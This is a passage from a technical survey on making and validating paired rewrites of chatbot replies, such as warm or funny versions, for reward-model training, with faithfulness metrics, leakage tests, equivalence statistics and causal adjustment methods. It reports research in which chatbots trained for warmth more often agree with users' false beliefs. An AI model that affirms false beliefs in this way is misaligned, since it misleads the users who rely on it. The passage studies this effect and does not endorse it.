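Ibrahim and colleagues made the cold replies by having GPT-4o remove the warmth from the warm replies while keeping the information. If a warm rewrite had changed a date or a dose, the cold version would normally repeat the mistake. Since the cold replies did little harm, such mistakes can't have caused much of the damage.

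Under the cold prompt, GPT-4o had to remove reassurance and validation, so it probably deleted any sentence in a warm reply that affirmed a user's false belief. The control therefore can't separate the effect of a warm manner from the effect of learning to agree with false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold sets may differ in more than warmth.

They also tried adding the warmth instructions to the chatbots' prompts without any training. Accuracy fell here too, though by less and not as consistently. Altered training data can't explain this, which supports the second explanation. But the prompt still asked for validation, so it tested more than manner. The same instructions gave Shi and colleagues mixed results on trivia. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 73% to 62%, while that of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 66% to 69%. (Their scoring required an exact match, so it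 may have marked some correct answers wrong for their wording.)

Shi and colleagues directly challenge the warmth study in their main experiment. They built a similar training set of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on the original replies as well as on warm rewrites. The table shows average accuracy on three tests that both studies used, covering trivia, misconceptions and medicine.

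| Model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Most of the loss occurred without any warm rewriting. Shi and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between long conversations in the training data and short factual questions in the tests. They conclude that warmth is not the root cause but grant that tone still matters.

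Their results don't rule out harm from warmth. GPT-4o rewrote the warm replies but not the originals they were compared with, and it may have corrected mistakes while adding warmth, which would hide some of the harm. The misconception and medical tests were multiple choice, which leaves little room for a soft or evasive answer, whereas the warmth study used open-ended questions. On trivia, the only open-ended test of the three, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 scored 4 points below the versions trained on original replies, but DeepSeek's scored 9 points above. Their test of agreement with users had little room to detect an increase, because all three models resisted agreeing less than 7% of the time before training.

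Changed facts therefore probably don't explain most of the errors in the warmth study. It is still unknown how much came from agreement in the rewritten replies and how much from their manner. A researcher could find out by removing every warm reply that endorses a false claim and training on the rest.

If manner is the cause, checking the facts in each pair won't be enough to protect a chatbot trained for warmth, because faithful rewrites would teach the same habit. But both studies trained chatbots to imitate replies, and a reward component that compares replies may learn something else from them.

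### What people notice

Readers can judge whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, but one overall rating may hide a serious loss. *PeerPen* (2026) tested a writing aid for people who offer mental health support online. Participants rated 54 AI-revised replies, which averaged 4.33 for content preservation and 4.22 for style preservation. These ratings covered the whole scale and varied more than those for any other question. Some participants evidently got back replies that no longer expressed what they had meant.

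Participants also said the revisions suggested more actions than they themselves would have. That may help the person asking for support, but in a rewrite pair meant to vary only empathy, the added advice would be leakage.

### What automatic checks detect

Embedding similarity is among the most common automatic measures. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the measure compares the two lists. Texts that cover the same subject in similar words score high. Deleting a deadline from a reply barely changes the score because the deadline is a small part of the text, while adding a joke may lower it considerably.

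Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test that exposes this weakness. For each sentence, they made one rewrite that changed the style substantially but kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained an error. In one example, China's president lunches with the Brazilian president in the source sentence but with the Brazilian first lady in the faulty rewrite.

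Three people rated how well each of the 500 rewrites preserved content, and Pauli and colleagues calculated the correlation between each automatic measure and these ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no agreement.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.01 |
| BERTScore, which compares texts word by word | 0.11 |
| QuestEval, which asks questions of both texts | 0.21 |
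| Llama 3 70B, told which style was requested | 0.82 |

On existing collections of machine rewrites, which had no planted errors, BERTScore scored slightly higher than Llama (0.69 versus 0.64). Similarity scores work when the rewrites that change the most words also lose the most meaning. They fail when adding a good joke takes many new words but a serious error changes only one. A judge model given the requested style can allow for the new words. However, the six styles tested did not include humor or empathy, so the 0.82 result may not carry over to them.

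Entailment checks ask whether one text must be true if another is true. The direction matters, as four changes to the flight reply show:

| Change to the reply | Embedding similarity | Does the original entail the rewrite? | Does the rewrite entail the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the deadline | Hardly changes | Yes | No |
| Change it to 8 p.m. | Hardly changes | No | No |
| Add a free hotel room | Falls slightly | No | Yes |
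| Add a joke and keep every fact | Falls | Only if the checker ignores the joke | Yes |

A developer who checks only for invented facts, by testing whether the original entails the rewrite, will miss the lost deadline, because "You can rebook free until 6 p.m." entails "You can rebook free" when a traveler reads it before 6 p.m.

Fact-by-fact comparison applies the same test to one statement at a time, which shows what was lost as well as that something was. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, used it on doctors' replies to patients that language models had edited for empathy. Let $C$ be the facts in the original $d$, and $C'$ the facts in the rewrite $d'$. Writing $[d' \models c]$ for 1 if the rewrite entails fact $c$ and 0 if it doesn't, the two scores are

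$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}[d' \models c] \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c' \in C'}[d \models c']$$

Recall falls when the rewrite loses facts, and precision falls when it adds them. The flight reply contains five facts: the flight is cancelled, rebooking is free, the offer ends at 6 p.m., passengers can rebook at the desk, and they can rebook in the app. The funny rewrite keeps only the cancellation, the free rebooking and the app, so its recall is 60%. Its precision depends on how the checker interprets the jokes about the plane taking a personal day and changing its mind. If the checker takes the first to mean that the flight is cancelled and ignores the second, precision is 100%. If it takes both literally, it counts four facts, two of them invented, and precision is 50%.

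The average weights every fact equally, so losing the deadline lowers the score no more than losing the desk. A developer should set a separate requirement for facts that a reader has to act on.

Luo and colleagues avoid part of the problem with literal reading by extracting only medical facts. From "I'm sorry you're worried. Your PSA is 4.2", they keep the test result and ignore the sympathy. But some sympathetic phrases, such as "When you feel ready" in the reply about the dead dog's insurance, affect what a reader will do, and a check that ignores empathy could miss them.

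Luo and colleagues used 163 exchanges with patients who had had prostate surgery. A medical expert found occasional inaccuracies and speculation in the first edits, so the team added explicit limits to the prompt. They report that edited replies preserved facts better than replies a model wrote from scratch.

Simple automatic checks are worth running, but they miss a lot. For example, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* requires its editor to keep the word count between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original, and the funny flight reply would easily pass that check.

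Good scores after filtering can also mislead. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reverses a text's sentiment about one thing and tries to preserve its sentiment about others. It measures quality mostly on the rewrites that pass its filter and separately reports how many pass. For humor, the pass rate matters as much as the quality scores, because a strict filter keeps mainly the replies in which a joke was easy to fit. A reward component trained on those would have few examples of humor in replies full of deadlines and instructions.

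## Tests that reveal confounded pairs

A check on facts or word counts finds only the faults it was built to find, and many confounded pairs have other faults. Together, the eight tests below cover a much wider range. The first two can reject individual pairs. The other six examine the rewriting process over hundreds of pairs, because a change too slight to notice in one pair can still teach a component the wrong thing if it occurs in most of them.

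### Ratings by people and judges

The first test checks whether the target attribute changed. Raters see both replies in random order, without the rewrite instruction, and say which is funnier or that neither is. Without the "neither" option, three raters who saw no difference would have to guess, and a majority vote would pass half of the failed jokes. Requiring all three to pick the intended reply would still pass one in eight. A judge model can rate every pair while people rate a random sample to check how reliable the judge is.

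This test catches rewrites that failed or made the reply worse, but it can't detect off-target changes. Those changes may even help a weak rewrite pass, since a tidier reply can seem wittier.

In the second test, the developer asks the judge the same question about other attributes, such as which reply is more polite, formal, warm or confident, and computes a win rate for each, as Cho and colleagues did for their 13 styles. These should include a few attributes that the edit can't have affected. If both replies state the same facts but the judge rates the funny one as more accurate, its ratings probably reflect a general preference for that reply, which makes its other ratings suspect too.

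When both sides are rewrites, the judge also needs the facts from the original, because both rewrites may have dropped the same one, such as a deadline. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge given only an answer found no error in three runs, but flagged the answer when it was also given three source passages. Almost all of the improvement came from about a tenth of the source, the part nearest the claims, so a short list of facts should be enough.

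A developer can measure how much a judge misses by planting faults, for example by deleting the deadline from 50 good rewrites and counting how many the judge flags. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) includes a prompt for making controlled edits. The prompt is for rewriting a scientific sentence so that it claims more than its evidence supports, while keeping the facts, register and length fixed. The output format includes a statement from the rewriter that it preserved the facts, but this still needs to be checked.

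A panel detects changes only in the attributes it includes, so it will miss changes in "mentions a deadline" or "starts with an exclamation" if nobody has listed them.

### The round trip

The third test uses a language model to change an attribute of each reply and then change it back, and compares the reward model's scores for the original and twice-rewritten replies. If the rewrites changed only that attribute, the two distributions of scores should match. Reber and colleagues tried this with sentiment on replies from a public set of chatbot conversations. The distribution shifted, so the rewrites had changed something besides sentiment.

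It helps to look at each starting side separately. The paper prints ArmoRM scores for eight answers rewritten for length. After the round trip, the four that started short had gained 0.025 on average, and the four that started long had lost 0.009. The average across all eight is a gain of only 0.008, which hides most of the change in the short answers.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 math questions. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the questions exactly one version was right, and each version was right on about half of those. A developer should compare each reply with its own round trip and report the typical size of the change, regardless of direction, as well as the average change.

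Even a perfectly clean round trip doesn't prove that the rewriter isolated the attribute, because a change that reverses along with the attribute leaves no trace. Suppose a reward model gives $a$ points for a joke and $b$ for an apology, and subtracts $c$ for typos. The rewriter corrects typos, drops the apology whenever it adds a joke, and puts an apology back when it removes the joke:

| Text | Joke | Apology | Typos | Score |
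|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain original | No | Yes | Yes | $b - c$ |
| Funny rewrite | Yes | No | No | $a$ |
| Rewrite back to plain | No | Yes | No | $b$ |

The round trip changes the score by $c$, which reveals the typos, but double rewriting removes that kind of change anyway. The round trip misses the apology, which is present at both ends and so cancels. Double rewriting leaves this kind of change in. The two rewrites differ by $a - b$, so a developer who uses them as a training pair gets the missing apology along with the joke.

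In one of Reber and colleagues' sentiment examples, the original reply listed what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" provide, and ArmoRM scored it 0.107. The negative version said "unable to", which makes the list false, and scored 0.039. The version rewritten back to positive said that the degree "prepares you" and scored 0.109. The round trip changed the score by only 0.002, even though the positive and negative versions differ in truth as well as in sentiment.

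Once the funny version of the flight reply has dropped "6 p.m.", however, the rewriter can't recover the deadline. Comparing the facts in the original with those in the round-trip version will reveal the loss, which a score that doesn't account for deadlines would miss.

### Tests with a known answer

In the fourth test, the developer plants a correlation with an attribute whose true effect is known. Reber and colleagues did this by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. If the estimated effect of the vowel moves away from zero as the typos increase, the comparison isn't canceling the effect of the typos.

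The scorer can also be a few lines of code. A program that counts apologies can't respond to humor, so it should give both sides of a pair the same score when the specification keeps the apology. Any average difference is leakage, and running the code on every pair takes almost no compute. However, success with one planted or coded fault doesn't imply success with others.

The fifth test is for attributes whose true effect is unknown. The developer labels each original as funny or plain and as long or short, draws several samples of equal size in which the two labels are increasingly correlated, and repeats the estimate on each sample. Reber and colleagues did this with the sentiment and length of film reviews.

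The effect of humor shouldn't depend on how the developer drew the sample. If the estimate moves steadily in one direction as the samples change, differences between the originals are biasing it. An estimate that stays constant is less informative, because a side effect that occurs in every sample biases all of the estimates equally. The invented rewriter that always loosened the tone when adding a joke would give an estimate of 0.29 in every sample, although the true effect was 0.50.

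### Tests with classifiers

For the sixth test, the developer trains a small classifier to tell originals from rewrites and measures its accuracy on replies it hasn't seen. All versions of a reply should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognizing the topic.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a trained classifier identifies the source of a text better than a language-model judge does. They trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then asked those three models to recognize text from their own students. The three did about as well as guessing. A trained BERT classifier, much smaller than any of them, identified which of the three students had written a text 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

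High accuracy at telling rewrites from original text shows that rewriting leaves regular traces, but not that the traces do harm. If both sides of every pair are rewrites, both have the traces, but if only the funny side is a rewrite, the same accuracy is a serious warning because the component could learn to detect rewriting instead of humor.

In the seventh, more direct test, the developer hides the words that make one side funny and trains a classifier to guess which side had the joke. Neubrander and colleagues developed this kind of masking to adjust for confounding in texts that people wrote. In those texts, a classifier may succeed for legitimate reasons even after masking. For example, books may get better reviews than films, and a researcher would want to keep that information to adjust for it. But the two sides of a rewrite pair should differ only in the joke, so any success is a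 sign of leakage.

With its jokes masked, the funny flight reply reads:

> Your plane has [hidden]. Rebook free in the app [hidden].

The plain reply still has "sorry", "6 p.m." and "desk", which the other reply has lost. If other rewrites drop similar details, a classifier will quickly learn that the reply with the apology is the plain one. The developer can also check which words the classifier relies on to find what needs repair, including faults nobody had listed.

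A classifier can use the masks themselves to tell which texts have the attribute. Neubrander and colleagues prove that this can happen, for instance, when texts with the attribute contain one masked word and the others contain none. In the 27-word pair from the specification, the developer can replace both "the plane is taking a personal day" and "the plane will not be flying today" with the same marker. The two texts are then identical, so no classifier can tell them apart better than chance.

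Someone also has to decide which words make up the joke, because humor has no fixed vocabulary. Marking too few leaves part of the joke visible and makes the pairs look more confounded than they are, while marking too many hides leakage. Low accuracy is also weaker evidence than high accuracy, since a better classifier might succeed where the first one failed.

### Comparison with natural pairs

The last test compares rewrite pairs with natural ones, in which people wrote both replies and raters found one of them funnier. Liu and colleagues use both natural differences and rewrites to train their method to recognize an attribute inside a reward model. A developer can use the same two sources to check whether each off-target attribute shifts in the same direction in the rewrites as in the natural pairs.

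Disagreement between the human-written and rewritten sets is more informative than agreement. If people's funny replies contain apologies as often as their plain ones, but the rewriter's funny replies rarely do, the rewriter introduced the difference. If funny replies are more casual in both sets, casual wording may be part of humor, or both sets may be confounded in the same way.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
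|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind ratings of the target | Rewrites that failed or went the wrong way | All off-target changes |
| 2. Ratings of off-target attributes | Shifts in the listed attributes, and a judge's general liking for one side | Attributes that nobody listed |
| 3. Round trip | Changes that remain after the attribute is reversed, such as corrected typos | Changes that reverse with the attribute |
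| 4. Planted correlation | Artifacts that the comparison fails to cancel | Faults unlike the planted one |
| 5. Changed co-occurrence | Differences between originals that affect the estimate | Side effects that are the same in every sample |
| 6. Classifier for originals and rewrites | Regular traces of rewriting | Whether the traces favor one side |
| 7. Classifier after masking | Off-target differences, listed or not | Changes inside the masked words |
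| 8. Comparison with natural pairs | Side effects peculiar to the rewriter | Side effects that human writing shares |

### When one model rewrites and judges

Using the same model as rewriter and judge is convenient, but the judge may then miss unintended changes made by the rewriter. A model that treats apologies as filler will drop them when rewriting, and may not count their absence as a change when judging. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting pages cited by AI search tools, describes the risk as greatest when one model generates the rewrite, the response and the score.

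The best evidence on related models comes from a study by Li, Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 judged answers from students, smaller models trained on their outputs. The study measured how much each judge favored its own student. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias score averaged 23.6%. A score of 24% would result if each student won 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other model. But the score for GPT-4o and Llama was about zero.

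The bias shrank as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data. It was 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and 2.8% when the judge was from an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was smallest on questions with definite answers, like those in mathematics, and larger on subjective ones. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

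These judges chose between student models trained by different teacher models. In a pair with a matched control, one model wrote both sides, so a judge's preference for that model's style should mostly cancel out. Any bias from the judge and that model sharing an idea of what counts as a change would not cancel out, and the experiment didn't measure it.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. It used three models to check whether rewritten tasks kept their original meaning. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three, even though it also generated material elsewhere in the project. Leaving it out raised the rate of unanimous approval on every criterion, by 27.3 points on one of them.

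A strict judge can still score its own answers more leniently than other models' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may also score its own answers highly because they are good, and separates the two explanations by comparing the judge's scores with reference judgments. For rewrite pairs, people could rate the leakage in a few hundred rewrites by the judge and by an unrelated model. If the judge misses more leakage in its own rewrites than in the other model's, the developer should replace it. Starting with a judge from another company is easier, but models from two companies can miss the same leakage, so the human ratings are still necessary.

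### The precision of a win rate

If an off-target attribute hasn't changed, its true win rate is 50%. With 500 independent comparisons, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The observed win rate will usually fall between about 45.6% and 54.4% by chance alone.

Comparisons that share an original aren't independent. If $m$ comparisons share each message and their verdicts have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ comparisons are worth only

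$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If each message has five replies, as in the study by Cho and colleagues, and results for the same message have a correlation of 0.5, then 500 comparisons give only as much information as 167 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 3.9 points. In that study, professional replies from GPT-5-mini seemed significantly more empathetic in a test that ignored this correlation, but not in one that allowed for it. A developer collecting 500 comparisons should therefore use 500 different originals.

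### Why a non-significant shift proves little

Suppose a developer compares 100 pairs, and the funny version is judged more informal in 57 of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the data are compatible with no shift in informality and also with a large one. The difference from 50% isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that informality stayed the same, and a smaller study would have been even more likely to give a non-significant result.

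This mistake is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence was based on a test that had merely failed to find a difference.

Lakens (2017) explains the standard remedy in *Equivalence Tests*. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest shift that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one in each direction, of the hypothesis that the shift is at least that large. If both tests reject it, the researcher can conclude that the true shift lies within the margin, with the usual 5% risk of error. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within the margin.

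An ordinary test and an equivalence test can agree or disagree, which gives four possible results. The examples use a margin of 5 points, so the interval has to fit between 45% and 55%:

| Comparisons | Win rate | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Shown to be within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51% | 48.4–53.6% | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 58% | 55.4–60.6% | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 52% | 51.2–52.8% | Yes | Yes |
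| 100 | 57% | 48.9–65.1% | No | No |

The result in the third row does occur in real data. *NOLLI* (2026), which uses puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but they were at most 4.8 points, well inside the 10-point margin. For rewrite pairs, a shift like this is real and probably harmless. The last row shows the result that developers most often mistake for good news.

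### How many comparisons equivalence takes

Lakens gives a formula for the number of observations. For a single win rate, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and margin $\Delta$, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2 \, \sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 860$$

This gives an 80% chance of showing that the shift is within 5 points of zero when the true shift is zero. With 500 comparisons, the chance is only about 45%.

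The correct term is $z_{\beta/2}$ because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Singh's formula uses $z_\beta$ instead, which would give 619 comparisons here. With that many, both tests succeed only about 60% of the time.

The number of comparisons needed also depends heavily on the true shift. If the off-target attribute really shifts by 2 points, showing that the shift is under the 5-point margin takes about 1,700 comparisons. If the shift is 4 points, the same test takes more than 15,000. Developers who want a conclusive result from a reasonable number of comparisons need a rewriter whose side effects are well below the margin.

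Comparing two separate groups requires more readers. Under the specification for the flight reply, different readers judge how sincere the apology is in each version, because someone who sees both may guess the purpose. If they answer yes or no, a 5-point margin requires about 1,700 readers per group and a 10-point margin about 430. That is too many to recruit for one pair, so developers should show each reader one version from each of many pairs and pool the answers.

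The margin has to suit how the pairs will be used. Suppose the funny side clearly lacks an apology in one pair out of ten, and a judge who has to pick a side guesses on the other nine. The funny side will win 45% of the comparisons for apologizing. A margin of 5 points from 50% therefore allows a lost apology in a tenth of the pairs. That may be acceptable for apologies, but not for deadlines, which need a check in every pair.

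The developer should choose the margin before seeing the results. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a margin in advance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at 5 points on practical grounds and repeated the test with 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoided the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data support, so readers can decide whether it is small enough. For a win rate, this margin is the distance from 50% plus 1.645 standard errors, which comes to 4.7 points for a win rate of 51% over 500 comparisons.

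### Testing many attributes

A developer who tests 12 off-target attributes for a significant shift at the 5% threshold has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and none of the attributes changed. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. This gives a threshold of 0.42% for 12 attributes and 0.032% for the 156 off-diagonal cells in one of Cho and colleagues' matrices.

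The Bonferroni correction guards against false claims of a shift, but its stricter threshold makes every shift harder to detect, so it doesn't help someone who wants to show that there was none. Across Cho and colleagues' 16 matrices, 1,798 cells were significant before the correction and 1,347 after it. The shifts measured in the other 451 cells are as large as they were before the correction. As Cho and colleagues note, failing the corrected test is "not evidence for the null".

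The developer can claim equivalence only if every test shows that its attribute stayed within its margin. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) explains that the threshold then needs no correction for multiple testing, because one lucky result isn't enough to produce a false claim.

The opposite problem is now that good pairs will fail. If each of 12 independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, all 12 pass only 7% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,600 comparisons per attribute instead of 860. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) also reports that power falls rapidly as outcomes are added, and proposes an adjusted threshold that recovers some of it. Ratings of related attributes tend to move together, which also raises the chance that all the tests pass. It is still sensible to require only a few attributes to pass, and to use the masked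 classifier to look for differences in the rest.

### Keep, repair or discard

The results lead to a decision about each pair:

1. Discard the pair if blind raters don't find the intended side funnier.
2. If the joke works but the two sides differ in something that the specification holds fixed, repair whichever side is easier to edit. Then repeat the blind ratings, because the repair may have spoiled the joke.
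3. Discard the pair if it still fails after two repairs.
4. Otherwise keep it, provided that the batch it belongs to also passes.

To test the batch, the developer draws a fresh sample of kept pairs. Each attribute on the panel has to stay within its margin, and the masked classifier has to stay close to chance. If either check fails, the developer should change the rewrite instruction and make new pairs. Deleting the worst pairs until the numbers look right would mostly leave pairs whose faults the judge can't detect.

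The funny version of the flight reply was:

> Your plane has decided to take a personal day. Rebook free in the app before it changes its mind.

Suppose the raters find it funnier. It has lost the apology, the deadline and the desk, so it needs a repair. The second joke has to go, since it occupies the place of the deadline:

> I'm sorry, but your plane has decided to take a personal day. You can rebook free until 6 p.m. at the desk or in the app.

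This is better, but the traveler has to infer from a joke that the flight is cancelled, and the reply is six words longer than the plain one. In a second repair, the reply states the cancellation outright and the plain one gains a neutral clause, which produces the 27-word pair from the specification.

The remaining joke is mild. If most raters now say that neither version is funny, the developer discards the pair, even if it is otherwise well matched. If most still pick the version with the joke, the pair goes into the batch, and the developer then has to check whether the joke makes the apology seem less sincere. If readers find the apology less sincere whenever a joke follows it, changing the facts or the length won't help. The developer would have to discard those pairs and tell the rewriter to move the joke, perhaps to after the rebooking instructions.

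## Correcting for unwanted changes statistically

A developer who can't repair every pair could keep the faulty ones and correct for the faults in the analysis. If funny replies also tend to be more casual, the natural correction is to compare each funny reply with plain ones that are equally casual. This requires some funny replies that are formal or some plain ones that are casual. The invented rewriter gave every funny version an informality of 0.8 and every plain version 0.1, so its output allows no such comparisons.

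### Too much information or too little

Replies could differ in many ways besides informality, and nobody can list them all. Using an embedding to adjust for everything else in the text at once doesn't solve this, because a good embedding also captures whether a reply is funny. Replies with similar embeddings are usually alike in humor as well as in topic, tone and length, so there is no difference in humor left to compare.

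We can measure the problem with the propensity score, which is the probability that a text with given features has the attribute. One common method weights each text by one over the probability that a text with its features would have, or lack, the attribute as it does. If 98% of replies with certain features are funny, each plain one counts 50 times, so a single odd reply can shift the estimate substantially. If all of them are funny, there are no plain replies to weight.

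A cruder representation, such as topic and word count, keeps the propensities moderate but misses other confounders, meaning off-target attributes that affect the outcome and are more common on one side. Ignorability therefore calls for a rich representation and overlap for a poor one. Neubrander and colleagues call this the confounder trap, and they prove a limit on how much overlap can survive. For a representation $b$ with propensity $e_b$, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when guessing the attribute is

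$$R_b = \mathbb{E}[\min(e_b,\, 1 - e_b)]$$

If a text's propensity lies between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, even the best guess about that text is wrong with probability at least $\alpha$. The overall error must then be at least $\alpha$ times the share of such texts, which gives

$$\Pr(\alpha \le e_b \le 1-\alpha) \le \frac{R_b}{\alpha}$$

With 2% error and a margin of 0.1, at most 20% of the texts have usable overlap. A developer can calculate this upper limit from an ordinary classifier's error on new texts, because that error is at least as high as the lowest possible error. At 10% error the limit is 100%, so a high error rate doesn't show that enough texts have usable overlap.

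If a classifier can use embeddings of rewrite pairs to pick the funny version more than half the time, the embeddings encode the humor, unwanted changes, or both. The adjustment has to control for the unwanted changes but not the humor, and the classifier's error rate can't be used to distinguish them.

### Hiding the words that carry the attribute

Masking was designed for this separation and can also serve as a test for leakage. In deletion masking, the researcher removes the words that define the attribute before computing the representation. Neubrander and colleagues prove that overlap still holds on the condition that the remaining text gives no information about the attribute beyond what the true confounders give.

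They simulated documents with a known effect of 0.5 and estimated it 1,000 times. They represented the documents with a topic model, which describes each document by its mix of topics and ignores word order. Without adjustment, the estimates were too high by 0.110 on average. The table gives the average error for three standard adjustments.

| Method of adjustment | Full text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
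| Weighting by propensity | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| Predicting the outcome | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Both combined | 0.020 | 0.009 |

With the full text, 99.98% of documents had a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9. With masking, 1.7% did.

Deleting words damages the grammar that language models rely on, so for these models Neubrander and colleagues use replacement masking, which replaces each hidden word with a marker. The markers can reveal the attribute, as in the leakage test. The researchers therefore train the model on masked text, so it can't learn to rely on the hidden words, and then apply it to the full text. This version doesn't guarantee overlap.

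Both kinds of masking need a list of words to hide, and no such list exists for humor or empathy. A developer with rewrite pairs could try masking every word that differs between the two sides, but this works only on pairs that hardly need adjustment. In the first flight pair, it would hide the jokes, but also the apology and the deadline that one side lacks, which are the differences the adjustment needs. In the 27-word pair, it would hide only the joke, but that pair has no other difference in wording to adjust for.

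### Keeping only what predicts the outcome

A feature that doesn't affect the outcome can't bias the estimate, however well it predicts the attribute. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, use this to avoid the problem without a word list. They treat a text as having three parts: one that depends only on the attribute, one that depends only on other properties, and one that depends on both. The first part makes the attribute perfectly predictable, but the adjustment doesn't need to include it.

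Nobody can mark these parts in a real text, so Gui and Veitch replace each text with two predictions of its outcome, one as if it had the attribute and one as if it didn't. They train a language model to make these predictions. Texts with the same two predictions should be interchangeable with respect to the outcome. The method then estimates propensities from the two predictions alone.

The "not funny" prediction for a funny reply has to come from a model trained only on plain replies, so the method depends on how well that model handles jokes. The proof also assumes that readers always perceive the attribute the writer intended, which is doubtful for dry humor.

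Imai and Nakamura use a better representation of the text, the internal state of an open language model as it writes the text or repeats an existing one word for word. With the randomness switched off, the full state determines the text, so it contains all the information in the text. In practice they keep only the state at the last word, an approximation that worked well in their simulations. The state also contains the attribute, so they can't adjust for the state directly. Instead they train a network to compress it into a shorter summary, the deconfounder. Two separate branches of the network use this summary to predict the outcome, one for texts with the attribute and one for texts without it. They also estimate propensities from the summary.

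Their main assumption is separability, which means that neither the attribute nor the confounders can be a function of the other. They tested the method on 4,000 political biographies written by Llama 3, with simulated ratings. When the attribute was military experience and the confounders were sentiment and a topic about politics and education, the method had little bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. When the attribute and one confounder were topics that shared many keywords, every method they tried failed, including their own. Many of the estimated propensities were close to zero in that case, which is a warning sign.

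Using 5,291 real ratings of candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, Imai and Nakamura estimated that military experience adds 4.9 points. Gui and Veitch's method gave 45.7 points, which is hardly believable. All of its propensities were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

Neubrander and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation based on Amazon reviews, where the attribute was positive wording. The table shows the average error for a continuous outcome. TextCause is an older method that only predicts outcomes. The figures for Gui and Veitch's method come from a version that limits extreme propensities.

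| Method | Weaker confounding | Stronger confounding | Reviews with propensity from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.61 | 1.06 | – |
| TextCause | 0.52 | 0.78 | – |
| Gui and Veitch | 0.14 | 0.16 | 3–6% |
| Replacement masking | −0.04 | −0.07 | 87–88% |

The comparison somewhat favors masking. Neubrander and colleagues extracted the simulated confounders from the masked reviews, so masking could not hide any of them. In real reviews, a masked word such as "hated" may carry other information that matters.

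The two groups disagree about whether the network should also learn to predict the attribute. Gui and Veitch train theirs to do this so that it doesn't discard confounders. Imai and Nakamura blame this step for the lost overlap and leave it out. Neubrander and colleagues blame TextCause's poor results on the lack of this step, and keep it in their own method after masking the words that would make the prediction too easy. They didn't test Imai and Nakamura's method, so it isn't clear whether its summary would also miss confounders in the reviews.

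The size of the network also matters. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Imai and Nakamura (2025) simulated 5,000 texts with 4,096 features each. Sixteen of the features determined the attribute and affected the outcome only through it. The true effect was 1. A network of the right size gave estimates that were off by 1.7 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 96.5% of the time. A larger network kept information about the attribute that it should have discarded. Its estimates were off by 3.3 on average, and its intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. The confounding was deliberately severe, but even the right-sized network's average error was larger than the effect itself. With real data, the right size is unknown, and Imai and Nakamura advise choosing the network that best predicts outcomes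 for new texts.

### Erasing the attribute

Another option is to compute the full embedding and then remove the attribute from it. LEACE, the best-known method for this, makes the smallest linear change to the embeddings that gives the two groups the same average. On the data used to fit LEACE, no linear classifier can then predict the attribute from the embeddings better than a constant guess.

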